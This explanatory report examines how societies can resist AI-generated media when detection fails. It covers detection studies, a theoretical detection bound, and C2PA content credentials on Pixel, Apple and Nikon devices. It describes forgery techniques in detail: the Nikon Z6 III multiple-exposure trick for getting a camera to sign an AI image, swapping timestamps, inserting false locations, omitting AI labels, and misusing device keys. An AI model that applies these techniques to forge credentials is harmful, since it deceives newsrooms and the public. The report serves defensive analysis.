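# Societal resilience to AI-generated media without relying on detection

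## What changes when AI-made media can no longer be detected

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that AI has made or materially altered. A person with no training can now type a sentence and get a few seconds of video of an invented person speaking in a television studio, or supply one photograph and get a video of its subject moving and talking. Film-makers and advertisers use these tools, and so do fraudsters, political propagandists and people who make sexual images of others without consent. Since face-swapped videos began to spread online in the late 2010s, the usual defence has been detection, which means examining the content itself, by eye, by ear or with software, to judge whether AI made it.

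Detection depends on traces that generators leave, and each new generation of models leaves fewer. In November 2019 Brookings' *Fighting deepfakes when detection fails* forecast that automated detection was "likely to become impossible in the relatively near future". Seven years later this has not quite happened, but it is close enough to make defences that don't rely on detection worth studying. These defences, usually called societal resilience, limit the harm even when neither people nor software can tell a synthetic recording from a real one.

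### Three questions about one recording

Someone who sees a video of a finance minister announcing that the banks will close tomorrow can ask whether AI made it, who stands behind it, and whether its claim is true. People treat these questions as one, which did little harm for most of the history of photography because convincing footage was expensive to fake. Ferrara (2026) points out in *The Generative AI Paradox* that many institutions relied on this expense in their procedures, accepting a familiar face or voice as proof because few people could counterfeit it.

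Whether media was made with AI is a separate question from whether it is true. Genuine footage of an old flood is deceptive when posted with this week's date, even though no AI was involved. A charity can use a synthetic voice to present its annual figures under its own name, and the figures can still be accurate. *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) asked 504 people to rate news texts on two scales, one for whether a machine had written them and one for whether they were fake. Participants recognised truthful AI-written texts as machine-made only 44.6% of the time, worse than a coin toss, but correctly judged the same kind of text to be legitimate 65.8% of the time. This shows that readers can judge truth fairly well even when they can't identify a text's origin, although the study used no pictures or sound and its texts came from older models, GPT-4o at the latest.

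If fakes became perfect, someone with only the content to go on could not tell whether AI made it. Viewers could still check who stands behind the minister's video by looking for a signature or calling the ministry, and they could ask a bank whether the banks will close. But checking whether a claim is true often relies on other recordings, so doubt about one recording spreads to the rest, and a named source helps only those who trust it. Wihbey (2025) argues in *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More than Ever* that a certificate of authenticity is worthless to citizens who distrust the certifier or no longer care whether media is authentic.

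It has also become less clear which pictures count as AI-made. Modern phones use learned models that resemble generative ones to remove noise and motion blur and to merge several exposures. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) had to define "real" and "fake" before testing anything. It counts a picture as real if a camera captured a physical scene, however the phone processed it afterwards, and as fake only if a model invented the content.

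### What people and software could still detect in 2026

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent test of human viewers. They collected 271 real clips of one person speaking to a camera, a press room or an interviewer, and made 2,420 matching clips with seven current video generators. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched muted five-second clips and labelled each one real or fake. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) showed 87 people 36 clips of historical scenes, film material and nature. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) had twenty reviewers judge footage of crises. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, followed r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members argue over whether a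 picture or video is real, and scored their collective verdicts on 285 posts whose submitters knew the answer.

| Study | Who judged what | AI items recognised as AI | Real items called AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | Individuals, people speaking | 52.6% | 24.0% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Individuals, mixed scenes | 57% (mean of three methods) | 36% |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | Reviewers, crisis footage | 60.3% | 22.8% |
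| Elmas | A forum's joint verdict | 79.8% | 33% |

Read together, the two right-hand columns show that the volunteers did better than guessing, even though they recognised only 52.6% of the fakes. They called 24% of genuine clips fake, and viewers who applied that label at random would have caught only 24% of the fakes, so the volunteers had some skill. Their results varied widely by model. They recognised about three quarters of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, but only 25.2% of those that the open model LTX 2.3 had animated from a real first frame. That is almost the same rate at which they called genuine footage fake, so these viewers could not tell the LTX clips from real ones. It is also unsettled which technique fools people most. Animating a still image produced the easiest fakes to spot in Sarfraz and colleagues' test, at 79%, and the hardest in this one.

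The forum scored better, but its members wrongly labelled 55 real items as AI and missed 24 synthetic ones. Over the year of the study, the odds that they would call a real item AI rose by about 16% a month. Only 4% of their arguments tried to trace an item to its source. Most pointed to hands, lighting and other visible features, clues that disappear as generators improve. People do even worse with sound. The law firm Hogan Lovells, summarising the International AI Safety Report 2026, cites research in which listeners could mistake AI voices for real speakers 80% of the time.

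Researchers usually score detection software by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5. Shykula and colleagues tested nine published detectors, all trained on an older collection of face manipulations. On the new clips, the best scored 0.697, and one that had scored 0.943 on a benchmark of earlier deepfakes scored 0.498. For still images, von Stryk and Keuper tested twelve detectors on modern AI content, and none scored above 0.624. With alarm thresholds set on such content, the detectors flagged between 17% and 91% of real smartphone photographs. Almost all of those photographs came from phones released before 2021, so the test did not measure how the detectors treat the heavier processing in current phones.

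Commercial detectors do somewhat better. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi et al., 2026) compared 36 systems on 100 deliberately hard images and found that the commercial ones had a higher median score. But no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on fakes that circulated on social media in 2024, according to a summary in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

AI-made media still contains detectable traces. When Shykula and colleagues retrained one detector on clips from a single newer generator, it scored at least 0.931 on three commercial generators that were not in its training data. Even before retraining, it did well on the LTX clips that had fooled human viewers. But retraining on a different generator lowered its average score, so retraining is not a reliable fix. In a 2026 image-detection contest, the specialised system in *LOGER* (2026) scored 0.88 on the hidden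 test set, while general-purpose chatbots performed near chance on the validation images. Much of the failure therefore comes from detectors trained on older fakes. Someone who constantly retrains a detector and guesses well about the next generator can still detect many fakes, but voters, bank clerks and judges are seldom able to do this.

*The Verification Crisis* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) surveyed 21 AI researchers, policymakers, journalists and executives between July and December 2025, and 38% of them picked technical detection as the least effective of five strategies. That is eight people, and most of the panel was European. Detection's average rating, 3.4 out of 7, was also barely below the 3.5 for enforcement by platforms. No strategy scored well, and the highest-rated, public media literacy, averaged 4.8. However, the International AI Safety Report 2026 still counts improved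 detection tools among the measures that make societies resilient, according to CADE's summary, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

### A ceiling on every possible detector

Benchmarks describe detectors that exist. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that also binds detectors nobody has built yet. They wrote about text, but the proof holds for any two kinds of content:

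AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of real and synthetic content. It is the largest difference, over all sets of possible items, between the probability that a real item falls into the set and the probability that a synthetic one does. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

A detector with a fixed alarm threshold flags one such set of items, so its catch rate (the share of fakes it flags) can exceed its false-alarm rate (the share of real items it flags) by at most TV. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. Because the catch rate can exceed neither 1 nor the false-alarm rate plus TV, that area is at most the expression above.

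If the total variation distance (TV) between real and AI-made content is 0.1, the best possible detector would rank a random fake above a random real item 59.5% of the time (0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595). With false alarms on 1% of real items, it would catch at most 11% of the fakes. Catching 90% at that false-alarm rate requires a TV of at least 0.89, which means that real and fake content hardly overlap.

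The theorem does not establish how large TV is for today's generators. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV falls as models improve. They support this with toy data and with the GPT-2 family of language models, where larger versions came closer to human text, but this is weak evidence about video in 2026. The retrained detector's score of 0.931 is somewhat reassuring because, by the formula, it implies a TV of at least 0.63 between the two sets of clips in that test, though part of that distance may reflect how researchers gathered them. Makers can keep TV large on purpose by planting watermarks, which are hidden signals, in a generator's output. Watermarks don't help detect output from generators whose makers plant none, and skilled users can often remove them.

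Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but question its assumption that a detector judges a single item. When a detector has many items from the same source, small differences add up. The total variation distance (TV) between a set of n human-made items and a set of n AI-made items approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, provided the TV for single items is above zero. The number of items needed to reach a given AUROC grows as 1/TV², a factor of 100 at TV = 0.1 and four times that if the TV is halved. In one of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two passages from the same source together.

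Pooling makes detection more feasible when many samples come from the same source. A platform that suspects an account of being a bot, for example, may have thousands of its posts to pool. An editor with one clip from a stranger, or an employee with one phone call from a supposed director, has nothing to pool. A single video has many frames, but they depend heavily on one another, and Chakraborty and colleagues' extension of the theorem requires more samples when that is the case. Pooling also misses an account that posts genuine material for a year and then a single fake. If TV is exactly zero, no number of samples helps.

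### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Suppose detection held up much better than it has, and a detector correctly classified 95% of fakes and 95% of real items. If it checked 10,000 items, of which 1% were fake, it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes but also flag 495 of the 9,900 real items. Only 95 of the 590 flagged items, about 16%, would be fake.

The cause is the base rate, the share of fakes among everything the detector examines. Where half the items are fake, 95% of the same detector's alarms are correct, so a tool that performs well in a balanced laboratory test can be useless for screening a news feed. Overall accuracy hides this problem. A rule that calls everything real would be 99% accurate on these 10,000 items, and Deshmukh and colleagues note that a rule that calls everything fake is 79% accurate on their own collection, because 79 of the 100 images are fake.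 With the error rates of the student volunteers in the DF26 test, about 2% of alarms on the 10,000 items would be correct.

Each false alarm gives an excuse to people embarrassed by a genuine recording. The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by dismissing such a recording as fake. Brookings' *Is seeing still believing?* warned early on, in a passage that Election Law Blog reproduces, that candidates would be able to dismiss accurate recordings and that others would find their denials hard to disprove. The excuse can work without any forgery, as long as the public knows forgery is possible. Ferrara treats it as one of two ways a society can go wrong, the other being credulity. If people are taught to doubt everything, fewer will fall for a fake, but more will accept a liar's denial. A better goal than general suspicion is discernment, the ability to tell true or honest items from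 false or manipulative ones.

### Four families of measures

The measures that try to do without detection fall into four families.

Provenance is the record of where a piece of media came from and how it was changed. The open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) lets a camera or editing program attach this record, called Content Credentials, with a cryptographic signature. Authentic media can then carry evidence of their origin without any need to mark fakes.

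Prebunking, also called inoculation, warns audiences about false claims or manipulation techniques before they encounter them. Such techniques include scapegoating and presenting a false choice between two options.

Verification norms are rules requiring people in an institution to confirm a request or piece of evidence in a set way before anyone acts on it. A common one is the out-of-band check, in which the recipient confirms a message through a second channel that the sender did not supply, such as by calling a phone number already on file.

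Friction is any design feature that makes sharing slower or more effortful, whatever the content. It might help by giving people more time to judge whether something is true. In Loth and colleagues' data on news texts, judgements of truth that took longer than 34 seconds were right 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for quicker ones. That is a correlation, and people who think longer may simply be more careful.

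None of these families of measures explicitly involves telling fakes from real recordings, but a measure can depend on that ability without its designers noticing. Evaluating each family therefore means checking whether any step still requires someone to make that distinction, and what happens to the measure if that step fails. A single phrase in an instruction can create the dependence. For example, employees told to call back whenever a voice sounds odd will stop calling back once fake voices sound normal.

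## Google's Pixel 10: signing a photograph at the moment of capture

Google's Pixel 10 phones, which went on sale in 2025, attach Content Credentials to every JPEG photograph their built-in camera app takes. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) explains why Google signs ordinary photographs as well as AI pictures. When only AI-made pictures carry labels, people wrongly assume that unlabelled pictures are real, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Forgers also have no reason to label their fakes, while someone with a genuine photograph may badly want to prove that it is genuine. Google therefore sorts media by whether it comes with verifiable proof of how it was made.

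When a resident photographs a flooded street with a Pixel 10, the phone signs the photo just after the shutter press. If the resident emails the file to a local newspaper, the newspaper can use software to check the signature without contacting the resident.

### What the phone does

After the phone produces the finished JPEG, software calculates a hash of it. A hash is a fixed-length number that a public formula computes from a file's data. SHA-256, one of the formulas C2PA uses, gives a 256-bit number for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. A forger would have to keep trying different files, and there are about 10^77 possible hashes.

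The phone then writes a set of statements about the photograph, which C2PA calls assertions. C2PA (2025) lists twenty standard kinds and requires two of them in every manifest. One records actions, such as "created" or "edited". The other, the hard binding, contains the hash, which ties the record to this file. According to the worked example in C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, a camera would typically add information about itself and a thumbnail of the image. The phone hashes each assertion and lists those hashes in a short document called the claim.

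Anyone could write such a claim, so the phone signs it. Digital signatures use a pair of mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The phone combines the private key with the claim to produce the signature. Anybody with the public key can confirm that the matching private key produced the signature, but can't use the public key to sign anything. With H for the hash formula, the whole procedure is:

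- h = H(photograph)
- claim = H(assertion 1), H(assertion 2), and so on, where one assertion contains h
- signature = Sign(private key, claim)

The signature can be trusted only if the private key stays secret. The Pixel generates and stores the key inside the Titan M2, a separate security chip built to resist attempts to extract or tamper with keys.

A forger can generate a pair of keys too, so the newspaper also needs to know whose key this is. It can find out from a certificate, a signed statement in which an organisation called a certificate authority identifies the holder of a public key. Web browsers have long used the same kind of certificate to confirm that they have reached the right website. Google runs the certificate authority for its phones. Before issuing a certificate, it requires evidence from the phone's hardware that the phone is genuine, that it started up with an approved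 version of Android, and that the request came from the real camera app. The evidence also shows how recently the phone received security updates and that the key originated inside the security chip.

Certificates expire, so someone who checks the flood photograph in ten years will need to know that the phone signed it while the certificate was still valid. They can confirm this with a trusted time stamp, which is a signed statement that this exact file and its manifest existed at a given time. Devices usually get one from a server over the internet, but a phone in a flooded town without a signal can't reach the server. The Pixel therefore keeps its own clock in a secure part of its hardware, separate from the clock the owner can set. The secure clock synchronises while the phone is online and keeps running offline as long as the phone stays switched on. This means the newspaper has to trust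 Google's hardware for the time as well as for the picture.

The phone packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and embeds it in the JPEG.

### What a checking tool does

The newspaper opens the file in a program that can read Content Credentials. C2PA calls such a program a validator. Its work comes down to five checks:

1. It reads the certificate and looks for the issuer on its trust list.
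2. It uses the time stamp to confirm that the phone signed while the certificate was valid, and checks that the issuer had not revoked the certificate.
3. It uses the public key to verify the signature on the claim.
4. It hashes each assertion again and compares the results with the hashes in the claim.
5. It hashes the photograph again and compares the result with the hash in the hard binding.

If someone has darkened one pixel of the floodwater, the fifth check fails. The forger can put the new hash into the hard binding, but that changes the assertion, so the fourth check fails. Updating the claim to match makes the third check fail, because the old signature doesn't fit the new claim and the forger lacks the private key to make another. Signing everything again with a new key makes all the arithmetic correct, but the first check fails because no issuer on the trust list has certified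 that key. The forger would then have to get a trusted device to sign the fake, as someone did with Nikon's Z6 III camera.

A failed check shows that the file has changed, but not how much. The tool gives the same result whether someone darkened one pixel, added an invented crowd of victims, or merely re-saved the photograph at lower quality, so a broken credential is weak evidence of deception. A forger can also delete the manifest, which leaves an ordinary unsigned photograph. Social media platforms often remove manifests unintentionally when they process uploads.

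### How the record handles edits

If the resident uses an AI tool in Google Photos to remove a parked van from the flood picture, the file no longer matches the camera's hash. Google Photos therefore writes and signs a second manifest, which contains a new hash of the edited picture and a record of the edit. The camera's manifest stays in the file as what C2PA calls an ingredient, in this case the parent of the new version. A later edit adds another manifest, and a composite picture can have several ingredients, each with its own history.

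The newspaper can fully check the newest manifest, but not the older ones. Checking the camera's hash requires the original pixels, which the edited file usually doesn't contain. As C2PA explains, the editing program has to check the earlier manifest when adding it as an ingredient, and it records the result. Later viewers rely on that record. If the editing program was faulty or an attacker controlled it, they can't discover this by recalculating anything.

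The history can also have gaps. Someone might crop the picture in a program that ignores Content Credentials and then open it in one that supports them. The manifest the second program creates won't list the crop as a separate step. Under C2PA's rules, whoever signs that manifest implicitly vouches for the crop along with everything else in the picture.

The record of each action includes a label for how the picture was made, taken from a vocabulary kept by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. The IPTC reports that Pixel 10 phones label ordinary photographs "computational capture", a term it introduced in September 2024 for pictures that an algorithm has processed, for example by merging several exposures. If the owner uses the phone's AI editing tools, the label becomes "Edited using Generative AI". The phone can choose between the two labels without analysing the picture, because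 its software tracks which tool the owner used.

Google Photos adds credentials to any picture edited with its AI tools, but for other edits it adds them only if the picture already had credentials. An old photograph retouched by hand therefore gets no record, and its lack of an AI label means very little.

### Who decides which signatures count

Anyone can create keys and certificates, so how far a credential can be trusted depends largely on the trust list. In its early years C2PA used an interim list, which it froze on 1 January 2026. The list that replaced it is part of the C2PA conformance programme, which opened in 2025 and checks certificate authorities, the products that create credentials and the products that read them. A separate list covers the authorities that issue time stamps. C2PA still treats files signed under the interim list as valid, but only by the older rules.

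According to the *C2PA conformance program*, a guide from the Content Authenticity Initiative, the industry group that promotes the standard, an applicant signs a legal agreement and documents how its product generates keys, stores them and prevents misuse. C2PA then gives each approved product that creates credentials a maximum assurance level, which expresses how confident others can be that the product signs only what it should. The Pixel camera app reached the higher of the two levels, which requires stricter controls, including protection in hardware. The certificate contains the level, so a newspaper's software can read it. A phone may receive a lower level than its model's maximum, because the certificate authority also considers that phone's current security when it issues the certificate.

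Even at level 2, software remains a weak point. Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that the security of any claim depends on the camera app, the operating system, and the owner installing security updates. An independent security analysis, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, concludes that C2PA's system is too unreliable for high-stakes uses.

Google makes the phone, the camera app and the clock, issues the certificates, and sits on C2PA's steering committee. The conformance programme provides some outside control, but a reader who doesn't trust Google has little reason to trust a Pixel's signature.

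### Keeping photographs from being linked

A signature that proves where a photograph came from could also expose the person who took it. C2PA reduced this danger in version 2.0 of its standard, which defines the signer as a device or program instead of a person or organisation. Photographers can still add their names through an optional extension.

Even with the name left out, anyone could tell that two photographs came from the same phone if it signed every photograph with the same key, because the public keys in the two files would match. The police could then link an anonymous picture of a protest to holiday photographs that someone had posted under her own name. The Pixel avoids this by using each key and certificate for only one photograph.

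Google could still have kept a private record of who requested which certificate. Most such systems would require users to log in before issuing one, to keep fraudsters out. Google relies instead on the evidence from the phone's hardware, which shows that the request comes from a genuine phone without identifying its owner. It also says that its certificate authorities don't log internet addresses that could identify a user. Outsiders can confirm that two files contain different keys, but they can't verify Google's claim about the logs.

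Separate keys don't remove the other clues in a photograph, such as a face, a reflection or the view from a particular window. The manifest can add more. In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, the World Privacy Forum notes that products using the standard can record precise locations and details about the creator, and that users can remove only some kinds of information. C2PA acknowledges in its own study of possible harms that states might misuse the system.

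### Which devices sign in late 2026

The Pixel 10 is the clearest example of a phone that signs photographs by default. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* highlights a professional video camera, Sony's PXW-Z300, which can add credentials as it records. PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* lists Leica, Nikon and Canon as other camera makers that have adopted the C2PA standard. Adoption can mean a single expensive model, or a setting that owners have to find and turn on, so a list of makers is little help in estimating how many photographs carry signatures.

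*Apple Reference Image: A New Approach for Verified Photography* (Apple, 2026) describes a separate system, an optional mode for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. When the photographer selects it, the image sensor restarts in a restricted state and signs the raw pixel data before the phone's operating system receives it. Apple calls the result a digital negative. If the photographer later chooses to develop it, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, a group of Apple servers designed so that Apple cannot see the data they process. The servers check the sensor's signature and do only the processing needed to make the picture viewable. Apple's signing service then signs the developed picture.

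Part of Apple's criticism of C2PA's approach applies to the Pixel. If a phone signs a picture after its software has processed it, an attacker can feed in false data on the way from the sensor or take over the operating system, and signing at the sensor prevents this. Apple also objects that C2PA can tie a picture to a particular device or person, and that earlier systems took the time from the phone's ordinary clock. Neither objection fits the Pixel well, because it uses each signing key only once and has a separate clock.

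Apple and Google also date photographs differently. An iPhone collects a time stamp from Apple's servers about every 15 minutes and gets another after the photograph, which proves that the picture dates from between the two. The interval grows if the phone is offline. A Pixel records a single time even without a connection, but that time is only as reliable as the phone's hardware.

Apple has also planned for failures. It says it can revoke a single photograph or every photograph from one sensor (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Apple Reference Image*).

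Few photographs will benefit for now, because the owner has to select the mode and only two models offer it. MacTechNews' *Echtheitsbeweis bei Fotos* also reported that Apple was not launching it in China or the European Union.

### What a valid credential proves

If the newspaper's tool accepts the flood photograph, the editor knows that a key certified for the Pixel camera app signed the file at about the stated time, and that nobody has changed it since. If the picture was edited in Google Photos, the editor also knows which edits that program recorded. This proof of origin can expose some lies. If someone posted an old flood picture with this week's date, for example, the time stamp would contradict the caption.

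A credential doesn't prove that the picture is true. The resident could have staged the scene, pointed the camera away from the dry half of the street, or named the wrong town in the email, and the signature would still be valid. C2PA itself states that provenance alone can't establish whether content is accurate.

The hardest case to address is a photograph of a screen. Someone can generate a picture of a flood, display it on a good monitor and photograph the monitor with a Pixel. The phone will correctly record an ordinary capture. Signing at the sensor doesn't prevent this, because the fake image is already in front of the lens. Developers raised the same objection to Apple's system, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

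None of the five checks requires telling a fake from a real photograph. The tool compares numbers, so it will work just as well when generated pictures are perfect. Catching a photographed screen, however, requires someone or something to examine the picture for signs of the trick. Gregory (2026) reports in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that Apple already does some detection, using an AI model to score whether the raw data look like the output of a real Apple sensor. Gregory, who works at the human rights group WITNESS and had a briefing from Apple before the launch, adds that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether this analysis looks for photographed screens. If such analysis stopped working, a valid signature would still show which kind of device took the picture and that the file was intact, but a fake photographed from a screen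 would also have a valid signature.

People also have to fall back on detection when a picture has no credential. C2PA's official answer to whether people should distrust such media begins with "Maybe." Most genuine photographs still come from devices that don't sign, so an editor who rejected every unsigned picture would mostly be rejecting real ones. To use any of them, the editor has to judge them some other way, and the credentials on other people's photographs don't help.

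## Nikon's Z6 III: how a camera came to sign a fake

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released new firmware for its Z6 III camera, which it announced as its first product to support the Nikon Authenticity Service. The service adds Content Credentials to photographs and is mainly for news organisations and creators whose audiences need to trust their work. Photographers registered through Nikon's cloud service and installed a certificate on the camera, which could then sign its pictures. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack had made a Z6 III sign a picture it had not taken.

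### The flaw

Like many cameras, the Z6 III has a multiple-exposure mode that blends several shots into one JPEG. The first shot can be an existing raw file (largely unprocessed sensor data) on the memory card. Horshack owned two Z6 IIIs and had enabled signing on only one. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes how he photographed a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!" with the non-signing camera, moved the card to the signing camera, and blended that picture with a frame shot with the lens cap on. The signing camera had recorded only darkness, but it signed the blended JPEG, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's online checking tool accepted it.

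The firmware signed whatever the multiple-exposure mode produced, without checking that a signing camera had taken the first shot. Horshack had not broken any cryptography. The private key was still secret, the certificate was genuine, and the hash matched the file. PetaPixel suggested that Nikon could block unsigned files in this mode or leave multiple exposures unsigned. C2PA's format also allows a camera to list the older file as an ingredient without credentials, so that an editor can see where the gap is.

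Later that month Horshack produced a more troubling example. He generated a picture of a pug flying an airliner with Google's Gemini, converted it to Nikon's raw format with software he had written, and put it through the same mode. In Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, he stresses that this was a direct digital copy, not a photograph of a screen. So a tool that looks for traces of a monitor would have found none. The pug came out in two tones only because Horshack had not yet had time to write a proper colour conversion.

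### Why revoking the certificates did not settle it

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. This stopped photographers from installing new certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing images until they next connected to Nikon's cloud, which would remove the certificate. A forger could therefore keep signing fakes by not connecting the camera.

Nikon then emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reported this in September, although *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* dates the revocation to November. Honest photographers lost out too, because Nikon told them the credentials on their existing pictures no longer proved anything.

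Revocation only works if checking tools look for it. C2PA's software can check whether an issuer has revoked a certificate, but Horshack found that the available tools did not do so by default. His fakes passed unless he turned the check on. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checking program, to make the check the default, a change Nikon could not make itself.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* explains that the gap exists because C2PA deliberately made revocation checks optional to protect privacy. C2PA permits the tool to check a certificate only by asking a server about it, which can reveal to the server's operator that someone is examining a file signed with that certificate. If a phone uses a new certificate for every photograph, the query identifies a single picture. The tool could instead download a list of all revoked certificates and search it privately, but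 C2PA forbids this, and the paper recommends allowing it.

Months after the revocation, the researchers checked one of Horshack's signed AI images with two tools that C2PA had approved. Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid, and the other, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither showed the revocation, so an editor using either tool would not have learned the real reason to distrust the picture.

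Even a thorough tool needs a rule for pictures signed before a certificate was revoked. If a thief steals a key in June, photographs signed in May should still count, and a trusted time stamp can show that they were signed before the theft. C2PA included this in an early version of its standard, which lets manifests remain verifiable after a certificate expires or is revoked. Nikon had no safe cut-off date because the flaw had existed since the service began.

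The service was still offline a year later, in August, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). It had probably not returned by October, when the changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) covered lenses, menu names and exposure faults but neither the service nor the signing flaw. The direct damage was probably small. heise's *Photo news* notes that few people used Content Credentials at the time, and that the harm to the camera's role as the first link in the chain of trust was more serious.

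### Errors in the standard and its tools

Nikon's mistake was in one company's firmware, but *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* reports others in the standard itself and in approved products. In the version of the standard it studied, nothing in the signed data refers to the time stamp, so someone can replace the time stamp without breaking the signature. The Content Authenticity Initiative's tool displayed the altered dates with no warning. This makes a credential less useful for exposing an old picture with a new caption.

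Location data had a similar problem. The Pixel 10 Pro stores a photograph's location outside the part of the file that the hash protects, which C2PA permits so that people can remove private details. The researchers inserted a false location into a signed photograph, and an approved tool, ProofMode Verify, displayed it as if nothing had changed.

Errors can also make genuine files fail the checks. An unaltered image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates.

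C2PA's approval process might not catch any of this, because it relies largely on what companies report about their own products and doesn't examine their code. Google and C2PA have since adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, Google in the Pixel 10 Pro and C2PA in version 2.3 of the standard. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the rest.

### Stolen keys

Horshack had to pass each fake through a camera, but a forger who gets the private key can sign any number of files on an ordinary computer. Nikon has had a key exposed before. Schneier's *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked* reports that the security company ElcomSoft defeated an older Nikon system, unrelated to C2PA, because of the way it handled the private key.

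A forger may not need to copy the signing key if a program can use the device's security chip to sign a false file. Young, Vaughan and colleagues warn in the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) that most devices have strong protection against key extraction but very limited protection against an unauthorised program using the key.

In one scenario, an attacker generates a picture, removes its AI label and watermark, adds a statement that a camera took it, and signs it with a stolen certificate. A checking tool can reject the picture if someone has reported the theft and the tool's information is up to date. Otherwise, the tool will present the fake as a camera original.

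### Photographing a screen

A forger can avoid all this technical work by photographing a fake on a monitor. The heise commentary argues that this is less of a threat than people suppose, because an unknown person's picture of a president has little credibility compared with one from a well-known agency photographer at the White House. That argument is good when the credential names the photographer, but by default C2PA credentials now identify a device or program, which doesn't distinguish a forger's genuine camera from anyone else's.

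Depth data is a more direct defence. When a photo is taken, Sony's Camera Authenticity Solution records depth information that Sony can later use to verify that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a screen. As of December 2026, it works only for still photographs, and the signing licence costs $24.99 a year.

Measuring depth involves examining the scene, but it doesn't depend on flaws in AI pictures, because even a perfect generated image is flat when shown on a flat monitor. A forger would need a display or a physical model with convincing depth, so progress in image generation alone won't defeat the check. Failing the check is weaker evidence than passing it, since genuine photos of documents and murals also show flat surfaces.

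### Valid credentials that leave something out

A record can mislead even when its signature is valid and the device is working properly. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that checking a signature can't reveal events that nobody recorded.

Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, tested this with 500 AI-generated images. They put an invisible watermark in each and then signed it with a manifest stating only that a photo editor had edited it. C2PA doesn't require the field that discloses AI origin, and the manifest left it out. The signatures were valid, but the watermarks in the same files identified the images as synthetic. In practice, a forger would also need an approved program that lets its user omit the AI label, because the researchers used certificates they had made themselves, which no public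 trust list would include.

They also built a check that reads the manifest and the watermark together, and it classified all 3,500 test files correctly, including compressed and cropped ones. This is a form of detection, but the software looks for a planted signal rather than judging whether a picture looks real. It can work only if the generator added a watermark, and Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking.

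### What Microsoft counted as high confidence

Since every method has gaps, Young and colleagues examined what happens when a company uses three at once. They start with a file that its maker signs in a secure data centre, with a C2PA manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the content that stays the same after minor edits, so a database can match altered copies. The watermark and fingerprint both lead to a stored copy of the manifest, in case someone strips the original from the file.

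Attacks and errors can leave these methods in many different states. The manifest might be missing, for example, while the watermark is readable and the fingerprint matches. The study identified 60 combinations of results, of which only 20 gave high confidence. Those 20 come down to two situations:

- The file has a valid manifest, and its hash matches the content.
- The manifest is missing, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the content.

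Both depend on an exact hash match. If someone has cropped the picture, a surviving watermark still suggests where it came from, but Young and colleagues rate this evidence as low confidence. A fingerprint match alone never gives high confidence, because different pictures can produce the same fingerprint. They recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results and leave the rest to forensic investigators.

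The combinations are not equally likely, so the figure of 20 out of 60 is not a success rate. Most files today have no manifest. "High confidence" means only that the file and the signer's statements are unchanged, not that the statements were accurate. Microsoft is willing to vouch for their accuracy too when it has both generated and signed the file online.

The study reached a harsher conclusion about cameras. It found that high confidence is unattainable when a conventional offline device adds the credentials, because the device's owner may control its software, including the program that writes the manifest. The proposed remedy is a secure enclave, an isolated part of the hardware that runs protected code and holds the keys. Phones are already fairly close to this, since Android and iOS can detect some tampering and provide cryptographic evidence of which program is running. Personal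 computers are much harder to secure because their owners can usually change anything.

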